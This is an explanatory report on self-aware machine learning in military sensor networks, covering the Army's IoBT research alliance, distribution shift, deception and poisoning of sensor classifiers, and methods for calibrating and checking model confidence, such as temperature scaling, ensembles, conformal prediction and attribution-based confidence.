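# Self-aware machine learning in military sensor networks: monitoring reliability, detecting deception and adapting during missions

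## What military sensor networks do and what self-awareness means in them

A military Internet of Things is a network of sensors, vehicles, drones, radios and computers that share data and act on it. The US Army calls it the Internet of Battlefield Things (IoBT). These networks monitor roads, track vehicles, follow soldiers' health and help to move supplies. Machine learning interprets much of the data because no staff is large enough to monitor every microphone and camera. A commander's understanding of the situation therefore depends on models that may be wrong. In engineering, "self-aware" does not imply consciousness; it describes a network that estimates its own state, reliability and limits, and uses those estimates to choose its actions.

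The research agenda goes back to a planning meeting that the US Army Research Laboratory held in November 2015. *The Internet of Battle Things* (Kott, Swami and West, 2016) reports that the participants expected sensors, munitions, vehicles, robots and wearable devices to communicate and plan together, with perhaps a million connected things per square kilometre where an army uses a large city's civilian devices. The participants expected such networks to become dominant in warfare within 20 to 30 years.

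Current examples are smaller. *Natural Language Interaction with Databases on Edge Devices* (2025) uses an Army installation, the Multi-Purpose Sensing Area, as its test case. The installation has 13 towers within three miles of each other, which mostly measure the weather. *The CAPSARII Approach to Cyber-Secure Wearable, Ultra-Low-Power Networked Sensors* (2026) describes the CAPSARII project, which is funded by the European Defence Fund and is developing wearable health sensors for soldiers. A computer on or near the wearable first analyzes the data, then sends only the relevant part to a server.

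### What sets them apart from civilian networks

Kott and colleagues treat the opponent as the most important difference between military and civilian networks. A network of thermostats has to survive dead batteries and bad software, but a military network also has to survive people who shoot at its devices, jam its radio channels, cut off its power, plant malware in it and show its sensors things that are not what they seem. Abdelzaher, Ayanian and colleagues (2018), in *Toward an Internet of Battlefield Things*, also identify resilience to "a much larger spectrum of threats" as the distinguishing problem.

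The links are also weak. Looking 30 years ahead, Kott and colleagues expected a consumer's data to travel a few metres by radio before reaching fibre, and a soldier's data to travel at least a few kilometres. Civilian systems commonly send heavy computation to distant data centres (the cloud). A tactical network cannot count on that because bandwidth is scarce and delays and breaks are common (Fraga-Lamas and Fernández-Caramés, 2023, *Tactical Edge IoT in Defense and National Security*). The computation therefore moves to edge devices, which are small computers at or near the sensors. These must be light and use little power, as Kott (2018) points out in *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things*, and enemy interference prevents them from relying on a larger computer elsewhere. This also limits self-monitoring, because running ten copies of a model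 to see whether they agree takes roughly ten times the computation, and the device may barely be able to run one.

Military sensor networks may also include devices the military does not own. The University of Illinois, which leads the Army's main research effort on the subject, distinguishes blue networks, which are secure and belong to the military, from gray ones, which are often civilian and may not be trustworthy, and red ones, which belong to the adversary. A force that borrows gray devices cannot assume much about how they behave and has to learn it during the operation. Working with allies adds complications too, because each nation may have its own policies and rules about whom to trust. *Agentic-ZTA* (2026) models a coalition of this kind, in which two nations each run drones, ground sensors, ground vehicles and wearables.

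The task itself also changes. A factory sensor may do the same job for years, but Kott writes that priorities, objectives and rules of engagement change rapidly on a battlefield. A system has few examples from which to learn the new task. Most lack useful labels, and the enemy may have planted some of them. Eight years later, *Collaborative Zone-Adaptive Zero-Day Intrusion Detection for IoBT* (Pasdar, Kasra Kermanshahi and colleagues, 2026) lists much the same difficulties for a different problem, detecting cyberattacks in network traffic. In its method, zones share what they learn, but the paper leaves open what happens when a participant submits corrupted updates.

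### The IoBT alliance and its demand for self-awareness

On 3 March 2017 the Army Research Laboratory announced plans for a research alliance. Its notice, *Internet of Battlefield Things (IoBT) Collaborative Research Alliance (CRA)* (SAM Daily, 2017), defines an IoBT as a set of interconnected things whose properties include being "self-aware, continuously learning, autonomous, and autonomic". In computing, "autonomic" describes systems that manage themselves, roughly as a body regulates its heartbeat. The laboratory also warned that the Army would have to use things it does not control and cope with deceptive data. It asked for research on finding and combining devices to suit a goal, on autonomic networks, and on processing data across many machines, with security as part of all three.

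That October the laboratory chose the Alliance for IoBT Research on Evolving Intelligent Goal-driven Networks (IoBT REIGN), a consortium led by the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. It gave the consortium $25 million for the first five years of a potential ten. According to the university, a network would have to take stock of its resources and reassemble itself as a mission evolves. It would also have to be "self-aware" and reason about its own goals, state and vulnerabilities, so that it does what the commander wants. The U.S. Army's announcement, *Battlefield internet technologies, interconnected robots focus of new Army programs* (2017), described self-optimizing, self-healing and self-protecting behaviour in a setting where deception "will be the norm".

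All this is a list of requirements. Neither the notice nor the university's statement gives a measure by which to tell whether a system knows its own vulnerabilities. (DARPA, the US defence research agency, made a related demand of learning systems in its Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme.)

The Army renewed the alliance in 2022. *IoBT REIGN Alliance receives 5-year extension worth up to $25.5M* (Applequist, 2022) reports that the next phase would address networks of hundreds to tens of thousands of devices, the use of several kinds of sensor to counter deception, and adaptation to fast change. In 2026, IoBT REIGN's *Contact* page still named Tarek Abdelzaher of Illinois as director. It listed ten institutions, including Stanford, Texas A&M, Georgetown and the US Military Academy, which were not original members. It no longer listed the University of California, Berkeley, an original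 member. The alliance's document archive lists a plan for years 8 and 9 and a meeting in March 2025. The original ten-year term, counted from the first award, ends in late 2027.

### A valley with twenty sensors

In an invented example, twenty ground sensors lie along a road through a valley, each with a microphone and a geophone, which measures vibration in the soil. Two camera drones can each inspect one spot at a time until their batteries run out. The sensors radio short summaries to a gateway, a small computer on the hillside that runs the model. The gateway's link to headquarters works only some of the time. The order is to report every vehicle on the road and whether it is real or a decoy, because the opponent also sends out light carts that sound like trucks. Halfway through the mission, the order changes because a civilian relief convoy is coming. The network must now warn the convoy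 of tracked vehicles within a minute of their appearance.

Parts of this already exist. Buyukkalayci, Pak and colleagues (2026), in *A Recommendation System Approach for Interference-Robust Sensor Subset Selection*, used cheap microphones to choose which nodes in a field should switch on their cameras as a vehicle drove around. Every 200 milliseconds their model picked three nodes, and the pick counted as right if it included the node nearest to the vehicle. In an open field with ten nodes, a model that used only loudness was right 99.4% of the time. At a hilly site with six nodes, next to a construction zone and with wind, voices and passing cars, the same kind of model, trained from scratch on that site, was right 80.4% of the time. Picking three of the six nodes at random would be right 50% of the time. Splitting the sound into seven frequency bands raised accuracy at the noisy site to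 98.4%.

The two sites also differed in layout and vehicle, so noise may not explain the whole gap. Nobody was trying to fool the microphones. The timing of the errors matters most for self-awareness. The loudness-based methods did much worse during noisy periods than outside them, so the 80.4% average understated performance in quiet periods and overstated it in noisy ones. A commander needs to know whether the current period is quiet or noisy.

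### How a classifier learns and answers

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several classes. To make one for the valley, engineers record many passages on a test range and label each recording "vehicle", "decoy" or "neither". The program turns each recording into a row of numbers, such as the energy in each frequency band, and passes them through a formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out arbitrary, so the first answers are arbitrary too. Training compares each answer with the label, computes a penalty for the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the penalty. After many repetitions, the formula sorts the training recordings well, along with new recordings that resemble them.

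The formula produces a raw score z for each class. A common last step, called softmax, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

p(class) = exp(z of that class) / sum of exp(z) over all classes

Scores of 2 for "vehicle", 0 for "decoy" and −1 for "neither" become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 (rounded), so the gateway reports a vehicle with 84% confidence. The formula guarantees that the shares sum to 1, but not that 84% of such reports are correct. If hail hits the sensor's casing and no training recording contained hail, the three shares still sum to 1, and one of them may still be 0.95, because the program has no output for sounds unlike any in its training recordings.

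Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use. If x is a recording and y its true class, the pairs (x, y) in the valley follow a different probability distribution from the pairs on the test range. Rain may soften the ground and change the vibrations. The opponent may build heavier decoys, so that a vibration that used to indicate a vehicle now indicates a decoy. Or the proportion of vehicles to decoys may change while each still sounds the same, which does more damage than one might expect.

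If half the traffic is real, a classifier that recognises 90% of real vehicles and mistakes 10% of decoys for real ones will be correct in 90% of its "vehicle" reports. If the opponent then sends nine decoys for every real vehicle, 100 passages will include ten real vehicles, which produce nine correct reports, and 90 decoys, which produce nine false ones. Half the "vehicle" reports are now wrong, although the model and the sensors work exactly as before.

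People who build such systems know this problem well. The subtitle of *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios* (2026), a paper on detecting drones by sound, lists noise, domain shift (another term for distribution shift) and weak labels. The convoy order creates a different problem. The sounds in the valley stay the same, but what the model must report changes. Nobody labelled the training recordings "tracked" or "wheeled", so even a model that was perfect under the first order lacks the classes it needs for the second.

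### Natural change, faults and deception

Suppose sensor 7 starts to report much weaker vibrations than its neighbours. Rain may have changed the soil around it, its mount may have come loose, or the opponent may control it. All three can produce the same readings, but they require different responses. After rain, the model should learn the new pattern. If the mount is loose, the gateway should leave the sensor out. If the opponent controls the sensor, the model must not learn the new pattern.

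Deception can enter at several points. The opponent may alter what a working sensor picks up. A decoy cart does this crudely. An adversarial example is more precise. It is an input deliberately altered to make a particular model misread it, sometimes with a change that a person would hardly notice. In both cases the sensor accurately records what reaches it, so a different kind of sensor may help. Applequist gives the example of a camera that an adversary has tricked into missing a tank, while a vibration sensor still detects the tank approaching.

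An opponent who controls a sensor or its connection can send false readings without anything happening on the road. Engineers call such a device a compromised node. Examining the sound it reports may not expose the deception, because the sound could be a genuine recording from last week. Comparing the report with those from neighbouring sensors is more likely to expose it.

Poisoning happens earlier, when the opponent corrupts the data or updates from which the model learns, and so damages its weights. During the mission, every sensor can work correctly and every input can be unaltered, but the model still errs where the opponent intended. A network that keeps learning in the field can be poisoned throughout the mission. Kott and colleagues write that "any measure of normalcy can be defeated by effective deception", and describe a version of poisoning that needs no access to any computer.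 The enemy repeats some harmless activity, such as sending empty carts across the valley every night for a week, until the network has learned to treat it as normal, then hides a real operation inside it.

They also suggest, more hopefully, that "lying consistently is difficult", especially to many sensors of different kinds. A cart with a loudspeaker may sound like a truck, but it does not shake the ground like one. Both remarks are conjectures from a planning meeting, and the second depends on the sensors being independent. If the opponent controls the gateway through which all twenty sensors report, having many sensors does not make deception harder.

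### Self-awareness as a loop of five steps

A self-aware network repeats five steps: monitor, diagnose, decide, adapt, check.

Monitoring means collecting evidence about the network itself as well as about the road. In the valley, this includes the model's confidence, the agreement between microphones and geophones, battery levels, late or missing messages, and how much today's sounds differ from the training recordings. Diagnosing means working out what caused a bad sign, which could be natural change, a fault, deception, or an order the model was never built for. The evidence will often fit more than one explanation.

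The gateway decides what to do based on the diagnosis and the harm an error would cause. It can carry on, wait for more data, send a drone to look, hand the matter to a person, or switch to a fallback, a simpler rule whose behaviour its operators understand better. Adapting means making a change that lasts beyond the single case, such as to the model's weights, the set of sensors it uses, or the threshold for an alarm. The network then checks whether the change helped and undoes it if not. This check is hard in the field because nobody supplies the true labels. If the gateway has retrained its model on the model's own guesses, agreement with those guesses doesn't show that the change helped, so the gateway needs outside evidence, such as a drone's picture of the vehicle. The quality of that evidence depends on the drone's camera and the link that carries the picture.

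The alliance's present aims fit this loop fairly well. IoBT REIGN's *Resiliency* page describes a system that can "quickly take confident actions when possible, and slow down and recalibrate" as its surroundings change. That confidence can be misplaced, because the network estimates its own reliability on the same small computers, and largely from the same sensors, that produce the vehicle reports, so the estimate can be wrong for the same reasons. An opponent can also attack the estimate, either by making a failing network look healthy or by making a healthy one rate itself unreliable until it stops reporting. Calling a network self-aware therefore means only that it produces such estimates and acts on them. How often they are right has to be measured separately, and how much a commander should let the network do without approval is also a separate question.

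## Estimating whether a single output can be trusted

When the gateway reports a vehicle with 84% confidence, it is not necessarily right 84% of the time. Engineers can measure how far off the confidence score is, correct it, or replace it with a better measure. These methods work fairly well while the road sounds like the test range, but the evidence for them is much more mixed once the sounds change.

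### Why the raw score misleads

During training, the usual penalty for one recording is −ln(p), where p is the share that the model gives to the correct class. The penalty is 0.105 for a share of 0.90 and 0.010 for a share of 0.99. Continued training therefore drives the model's scores further apart even when it already classifies almost every training recording correctly, because doing so still reduces the penalty. The largest share then climbs towards 1 on new recordings too, including those the model gets wrong.

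In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) observed this in a 110-layer network that they trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, its error rate on new photographs fell from 29% to 27%, but its probabilities became less accurate and its average penalty on the same photographs got worse. The deep network's average confidence was well above its accuracy, whereas LeNet, a much smaller and older design, had an average confidence close to its accuracy on this data. Guo and colleagues linked the problem to larger networks and to weaker restraints on the weights during training, but they did not claim to have shown the cause.

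### Calibration and its error

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its record, so that 80% of all outputs with confidence 0.8 are correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers run the model on labelled recordings, sort the outputs into bins by confidence, and compute

ECE = sum over all bins of (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

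where n_b is the number of outputs in bin b and n is the total.

Suppose the gateway makes 1,000 vehicle reports with an average confidence of 0.90, and a later check finds 750 of them correct. If all the reports fall into one bin, the error is |0.75 − 0.90| = 0.15. A commander who reads "90%" expects one report in ten to be false, but one in four is. Now suppose the reports fall into two bins of 500, one with a confidence of 0.95 and 400 correct reports, the other with a confidence of 0.85 and 350 correct reports. Each bin has a gap of 0.15, so the weighted average is also 0.15.

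A model with a low calibration error can still give misleading confidence in particular conditions. Suppose a model attaches 0.80 to every report. In quiet hours it makes 800 reports and 720 are right. In noisy hours it makes 200 and only 80 are right. Overall, 800 of 1,000 are correct, so the calibration error is zero, yet in a noisy hour the commander reads "80%" on reports that are right 40% of the time. Errors from the microphones at the hilly site in the previous section clustered in noisy periods in much the same way. Many researchers therefore also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's probabilities and the truth, which improves when the model gives higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones.

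### Temperature scaling

The correction that needs the least computation is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by one number, T, before the softmax step. The scores 2, 0 and −1 gave shares of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. With T = 2, the scores become 1, 0 and −0.5, which give shares of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. "Vehicle" still comes first, so accuracy does not change. To choose T, engineers take labelled recordings held out of training and find the value that gives the lowest average penalty. This search takes a fraction of a second on ordinary hardware. The edge device then does one extra division per class.

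This simple correction works very well. Guo and colleagues used it to cut the calibration error on the 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26%. A more flexible correction with thousands of adjustable numbers raised the error to 25.49%, because it fitted the quirks of the small held-out set.

The method assumes that the training data, the held-out data and the data in use all come from the same distribution. A value of T from the test range corrects the model's overconfidence there, but may not elsewhere. The same T also applies to every output, so if hail on the sensor's casing produces the same three scores as a truck, both get the same confidence, whatever the value of T.

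### Ensembles, Bayesian networks and distillation

Different networks can fit the same training recordings about equally well and still disagree about new ones. To use this disagreement, engineers build an ensemble: they train, say, ten networks from different random starting weights and average the confidence they assign to each class. The ten mostly agree on a familiar truck but may disagree on a strange sound, and the average then shows less confidence than most of the individual networks do.

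Bayesian methods give this idea a firmer footing. Instead of one set of weights θ, they work with a probability distribution over all the sets of weights that the training data D leaves plausible. Nobody can compute this distribution exactly for a deep network, so the device draws S sets of weights from an approximation and averages:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/S) × [p(y | x, θ₁) + … + p(y | x, θ_S)]

The separate answers also carry information that their average lacks. Take two recordings for which the average is 0.5 "vehicle" and 0.5 "decoy". For one of them, every network outputs 0.5 and 0.5. For the other, half the networks output 0.99 for "vehicle" and half output 0.99 for "decoy". Entropy measures how spread out a set of shares is, and both averages have an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two classes. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual networks leaves what researchers call knowledge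 uncertainty:

knowledge uncertainty = entropy of the average − average of the entropies

Knowledge uncertainty is 0 bits for the recording on which all networks output an even split, and about 0.92 bits for the one on which they contradict each other. An even split from every network suggests that the sound is ambiguous, and a second sensor may help. Contradiction suggests that the training data was not enough to determine the answer, and more training recordings may help. Low knowledge uncertainty is weaker evidence, because if all ten networks learned from the same range recordings, they may share a gap and agree on a wrong answer.

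Besides the extra computation, S networks need S times the storage of one (Vadera and Marlin, 2021, *Challenges and Opportunities in Approximate Bayesian Deep Learning for Intelligent IoT Systems*). *UfM* (2026) measured time, energy and memory use on an Nvidia Orin AGX, a computer for robots and vehicles, in a task that estimates distances from images. With ten networks, estimating the uncertainty took about 90% of the total for all three. Ensembles may not fit on smaller hardware at all. In *TCUQ*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025) tried several methods on a microcontroller with tens of kilobytes of working memory, and ensembles for classifying small photographs ran out of memory.

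Some Bayesian methods save storage. Variational inference stores a mean and a spread for each weight, which doubles the storage instead of multiplying it by S, but the device still has to draw S sets of weights and run the network with each. Monte Carlo dropout stores one network and randomly switches off some of its units on each of several runs. This is easy to program, but in 2021 Vadera and Marlin found that the standard tools for moving a network onto Nvidia edge hardware removed the random step. They also note that loading the networks into memory can take longer than running them.

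*On the Effects of Quantisation on Model Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) found that reducing precision from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers or smaller does not substantially harm uncertainty estimates. Ten 8-bit networks take up as much memory as two and a half 32-bit ones. But engineers would probably also reduce the precision of a single network for the same device, so an ensemble of ten would still need ten times as much memory.

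Distillation moves the heavy computation from the field to the laboratory. A large ensemble, the teacher, processes many inputs, and engineers train one small network, the student, to reproduce the teacher's average answer and its uncertainty. They then deploy only the student. *Generalized Bayesian Posterior Expectation Distillation for Deep Neural Networks* (Vadera, Jalaian and Marlin, 2020), a collaboration between the University of Massachusetts and the Army Research Laboratory, compressed about 100,000 sampled networks in this way. The method draws one set of weights after another and updates the student as it goes, so it never stores all the networks.

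They then tested whether the student's uncertainty still separated familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. For a simple network trained on handwritten digits and tested on printed letters, the ensemble scored 0.944 and the student 0.670. With a convolutional network, a design suited to images, the scores on the same task were 0.888 and 0.882. On small photographs, the student sometimes scored higher than the ensemble. A student can therefore be as good as the ensemble or little better than chance, so engineers have to test each one on unfamiliar data before it replaces the ensemble.

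*QUTE* (2024) fits a miniature ensemble onto a small device by giving one network several lightweight output stages, which need only a single run. It reports models that are on average 59% smaller and 31% faster than the alternatives on low-power microcontrollers.

### Conformal prediction sets

With conformal prediction, the gateway outputs a set of classes that should contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%, instead of a single class with a confidence score.

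The engineers start with 99 labelled recordings kept out of training. For each, they compute an error score, which is 1 minus the share that the model gave to the true class. They sort the scores from low to high and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.70. In the field, the gateway includes in the set every class with an error score of at most 0.70, meaning a share of at least 0.30. Shares of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 give the set {vehicle}. Shares of 0.48, 0.41 and 0.11 give {vehicle, decoy}, so the operator can see that the object could be either.

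The 90% follows from a counting argument. Put the new recording's error score among the 99 old ones. If the new recording is no different in kind from the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions, so it falls among the lowest 90 with a probability of at least 90%. In general, for a chosen error rate α,

P(true class is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds for any model, though a bad model produces large sets. The device stores one extra number and runs the model once.

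Here, "no different in kind" means that the recordings are exchangeable. Every order of the 100 recordings is equally probable, so the new one cannot be statistically distinguished from the others. A shift breaks exchangeability. Suppose the sets contain the truth for 98% of real vehicles and 82% of decoys. With equal numbers of each, coverage is the guaranteed 90%. If the opponent sends nine decoys for every vehicle, coverage drops to 0.1 × 98% + 0.9 × 82% = 83.6%. An opponent can lower it further by choosing inputs that the model handles badly. Even without an opponent, the 90% guarantee is an average over all recordings, so coverage can be far below 90% on noisy nights if it is above 90% on quiet ones.

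Lamaakal and colleagues built a version for microcontrollers that keeps adjusting itself in use. *TCUQ* compares each output with the last few, because sudden changes in the model's class probabilities, internal features or labels can be signs that it is failing. It combines these signs with low confidence into one score and withholds the answer when the score is among the highest it has recently computed. This requires only one run of the model and a short record of recent results. In tests with corrupted and unfamiliar inputs, the score separated right answers from failures with an AUROC of up to 0.92.

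However, because the adjustment uses no labels, a threshold that follows the highest tenth of recent scores controls how often the device withholds an answer but not how often the remaining answers are wrong. If fog makes every output worse, all the scores rise and the threshold rises with them, so the device may release answers that it would have withheld an hour earlier.

### Attribution-based confidence

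Temperature scaling and conformal prediction need held-out labelled data, and ensembles need the means to train more networks. A force that receives a finished model from a supplier or an ally may have neither. In 2019, Jha, Raj and colleagues, a team that included researchers from the research institute SRI International and the Army Research Laboratory, designed a measure for this case in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*. Their attribution-based confidence (ABC) needs only the trained model and the input.

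The method alters the parts of the input that most influence the label and counts how often the label stays the same. A sound classification should rest on plenty of evidence, so removing a little of it should not change the label. One of the paper's pictures shows a yawl, a kind of sailing boat, with a printed patch that makes the network label it "banana". Masking the few pixels that contributed most to that label often changed it back to "yawl". The same masking did not change the label of the unpatched picture.

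The procedure begins with attribution, which divides the credit for an output among the input features. These features are pixels in an image, and in the valley example they could be the energy in each frequency band. Attribution methods compare the input with a neutral baseline, such as a black image or silence, and compute how much each feature contributed to the difference in the model's score. The paper uses methods related to Shapley values, which come from game theory and are used to divide the proceeds of joint work.

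Next, the algorithm divides each attribution A by the value x of its feature, drops the sign, and turns the results into probabilities:

P(change feature j) = |A_j / x_j| / sum of |A_k / x_k| over all features k

Suppose three frequency bands have energies of 4, 1 and 2 and attributions of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.2. The ratios of attribution to energy are 0.5, 1.5 and 0.1, so the probabilities of changing each band are 0.24, 0.71 and 0.05. The band with energy 4 contributed most to the score, but the algorithm changes the band with energy 1 most often because a small change there moves the score furthest. Random changes across thousands of pixels would mostly affect features that hardly matter, so the algorithm uses the ratio to focus on the few that do.

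The algorithm then makes many altered copies of the input, resetting features to their baseline values with these probabilities, and runs the model on each copy. The ABC score is the share of copies that keep the original label. As an illustration with 200 copies, a truck that keeps its label in 184 would score 184/200 = 0.92, and a strange sound that keeps its label in 46 would score 0.23. The score measures how stable the label is, not how likely it is to be right, so outputs that score 0.92 need not be correct 92% of the time.

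The mathematics assumes completeness, meaning that the attributions of all features add up to the difference between the model's score for the input and its score for the baseline. It also assumes that a linear relation between features and score dominates the attributions, because A/x approximates the score's sensitivity to a feature only in that case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which considers ABC as a possible safety monitor, notes that anyone using ABC would have to justify the accuracy of the attributions. It adds that a system would probably need a separate guard to monitor the environment.

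Jha and colleagues tested the ABC score on a network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The score was above 0.85 for 70% of the digits, compared with 19% of the clothing images in FashionMNIST and 26% of the printed letters in notMNIST. When they rotated the digits by up to 50 degrees, accuracy and the ABC score fell together.

So the score is informative, but a threshold of 0.85 would still make many errors. It would reject 30% of the ordinary digits and accept 26% of the letters, for which every answer is wrong because the network recognizes only digits. With 1,000 digits and 1,000 letters, it would accept 700 digits and 260 letters, so 27% of the accepted inputs would be letters. If there were nine letters for every digit, that share would rise to 77%.

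The attack tests used a range of digital alterations and three kinds of patch, with the patches tested on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large standard collection. The banana and toaster patches had a size setting of 25%, and the baseball patch measured 50 by 50 pixels. Most of the attacked images got low scores, but all the attacks targeted only the label. The paper acknowledges that small changes to an input can distort attributions, which leaves ABC and other confidence measures open to attack, but argues that fooling both the model and its confidence measure is harder than fooling the model alone. That is plausible, but the experiments did not include an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence.

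Some deceptions would score highly without any attack on the measure. If the opponent builds a decoy cart that shakes the ground like a truck in every frequency band, the label "vehicle" has plenty of evidence behind it and survives most alterations. A recording of a real truck, replayed from a compromised node, would score even higher. In later slides titled *Building Trustworthy, Resilient and Interpretable AI*, Jha places ABC under self-awareness and asks how a monitor that uses the same sensors and also relies on machine learning differs from the system it monitors. ABC is an extreme case because it checks a model by running that same model again.

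It also needs a lot of computing resources each time it is used. The researchers used a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. The table compares the rough computing resources needed per output, assuming ten networks or samples for methods that need several.

| Method | What engineers need beforehand | Storage on the device | Model runs per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Labelled held-out data | One extra number | 1 |
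| Ensemble | Ten separate trainings | 10 networks | 10 |
| Variational Bayesian network | A special form of training | 2 networks' worth | 10 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | A network trained with dropout | 1 network | 10 |
| Distilled student | A large teacher in the laboratory | 1 network of chosen size | 1 |
| Conformal sets | Labelled held-out data | One extra number | 1 |
| ABC, 200 copies | The trained model only | 1 network | 200, plus the attribution |

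A gateway could run ABC on the occasional report that would set off a costly response, but a microcontroller in a ground sensor could hardly run it at all.

### What happens when conditions change

By 2019, researchers had established that calibration gets worse under distribution shift even where accuracy partly holds up, according to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026). *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer image models were underconfident on familiar photographs, whereas the standard account was that networks are overconfident and that shift makes them more so. One of the three, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time with a calibration error of 0.094, which temperature scaling cut to 0.016.

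They then corrupted the photographs with effects such as blur, fog and noise, at five levels of severity. Accuracy fell, but so did the newer models' calibration error. For example, a hypothetical model might be right 86% of the time on clear photographs with an average confidence of 0.77, and right 75% of the time in fog with an average confidence of 0.72. The gap shrinks from 0.09 to 0.03 because the model was underconfident to begin with and its accuracy fell more than its confidence. Temperature scaling on clear photographs removes that initial underconfidence. In EVA, another of the newer models, scaling raised the calibration error at the two most severe levels by 0.018 and 0.034 compared with no correction. An army that calibrates such a model on its test range could therefore make its confidence less reliable in the field.

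Relying on this built-in caution would be rash. Hekler and colleagues adapted models to photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the photographs. Calibration error rose along with the error rate in every design, including the newer ones. The researchers suspect that the robustness on ordinary photographs came from training on vast amounts of similar data. The medical datasets had few classes and between 780 and about 109,000 images each. The training data for the valley's classifier, with three classes and only the recordings the range crews could collect, resembles those datasets more than ImageNet.

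The broadest comparison uses natural shifts, such as a new scanner, another hospital or a different location for a wildlife camera. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks. Ensembles of three models were better calibrated under shift than single models, whatever the correction method. The best results came from ensembles of foundation models, which learn first from very large general collections and then from the task's own data. Correcting each member before averaging worked better under shift than correcting the average. Methods designed specifically for shift did not reliably beat simpler ones.

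The researchers added pictures of surface textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the held-out data used to fit the correction. The pictures amounted to about a tenth of that data. This helped single models a good deal, improving their calibration under shift on all eight tasks, but it often harmed ensembles. Improvements under shift also often came with worse calibration on familiar data, so whoever prepares the gateway has to decide beforehand which matters more. In a further test, the researchers found that the foundation models' advantage came from their earlier training rather than their size. That is encouraging for small devices, although the models in the study are far too large for a microcontroller.

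*Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reduces calibration error on simulated data in which the inputs shift but the relation between input and class stays the same. The opponent's heavier decoys would break that condition. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) modifies training and reports a lower error than most rival methods on small photographs at every level of corruption. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that results on artificial corruptions like these do not always carry over to natural shifts.

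Language models show a similar pattern. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence both before and after reasoning. This improved calibration on two sets of questions unlike those in training, but clear gaps between confidence and accuracy remained. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) estimates confidence from whether a model's answers agree. When the language of the questions changed, its calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's raw probabilities. A variant that was very well calibrated on familiar questions did worse than the raw probabilities when the kind of mathematics problem changed.

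## Predicting errors and mission success from past performance

A commander deciding whether to send a camera drone over the valley needs a competency self-assessment, the system's forecast of how well it will do a given task under given conditions. Even a perfectly calibrated image classifier is useless if a headwind drains the drone's battery before it reaches the road. Engineers can build the forecast from records of earlier missions or from simulated ones, but its accuracy depends on how closely those missions resemble the coming one.

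### DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme

DARPA launched its Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) programme in 2019. In *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), programme manager Jiangying Zhou gave the example of a rider choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. The first car distinguishes people from objects with 90% accuracy in such conditions and has done this task more than 1,000 times. The second is 99% accurate but has done the task fewer than 100 times.

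Suppose the first car's record is 900 right out of 1,000 and the second's is 99 out of 100, rounded up. The usual 95% confidence intervals are about 88% to 92% for the first car and about 95% to almost 100% for the second, so the second is the better choice despite its shorter record. But both intervals assume that tonight's rain is like the rain in the records, and a longer record of the same kind of rain would not make that assumption safer.

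DARPA's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)* divides the work into four areas. Contractors were to give learning systems a memory of the conditions they had worked in, and to summarise the systems' behaviour as strategies, such as "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly". They would then combine these memories and strategies into competency statements that people can read, and demonstrate the result on military platforms. In September and October 2019 DARPA awarded four contracts, worth $20.9 million in total, to SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Teledyne Scientific & Imaging and BAE Systems. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics (2019), the plan was three years of research followed by one year of demonstrations.

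The best documented product is BAE Systems' MindfuL, software that monitors another machine learning system. According to BAE Systems' *MindfuL™ technology to provide transparency and build user trust* (2020), the company delivered a first version that could detect an environment the monitored system had not been trained for. The announcement also gives sample statements, with figures that are illustrative rather than test results. In one, a system has avoided obstacles 1,000 times in sunny, dry places with more than 99% accuracy. In another, it has done so only 100 times in rain, with 80% accuracy, and the software recommends manual override.

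Avionics International's *Understanding Competencies of Machine Learning Systems and Building Human-AI Trust* (2020) explains the method from interviews. MindfuL reduces sensor data to "topics" such as dark, rain or shiny, and stores how well the monitored system performed under each mixture of topics. It then compares the present mixture with the stored ones using relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions departs from another. As an illustration, let past data be 90% "dry" and 10% "rain", and today's data 20% "dry" and 80% "rain":

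relative entropy = 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.1) ≈ 1.97 bits

Identical mixtures would give 0. If the difference is statistically significant, MindfuL alerts the operator.

Julia Filiberti, a scientist at BAE Systems, said that this memory cuts the storage needed for video by a factor of at least 40,000, and that a year of video at 55 megabytes per second would fit on less than two terabytes. The raw video would take up about 1,700 terabytes, so a 40,000-fold reduction would leave about 43 gigabytes. That fits on a memory card, so even a small gateway could store a long memory if her claim holds.

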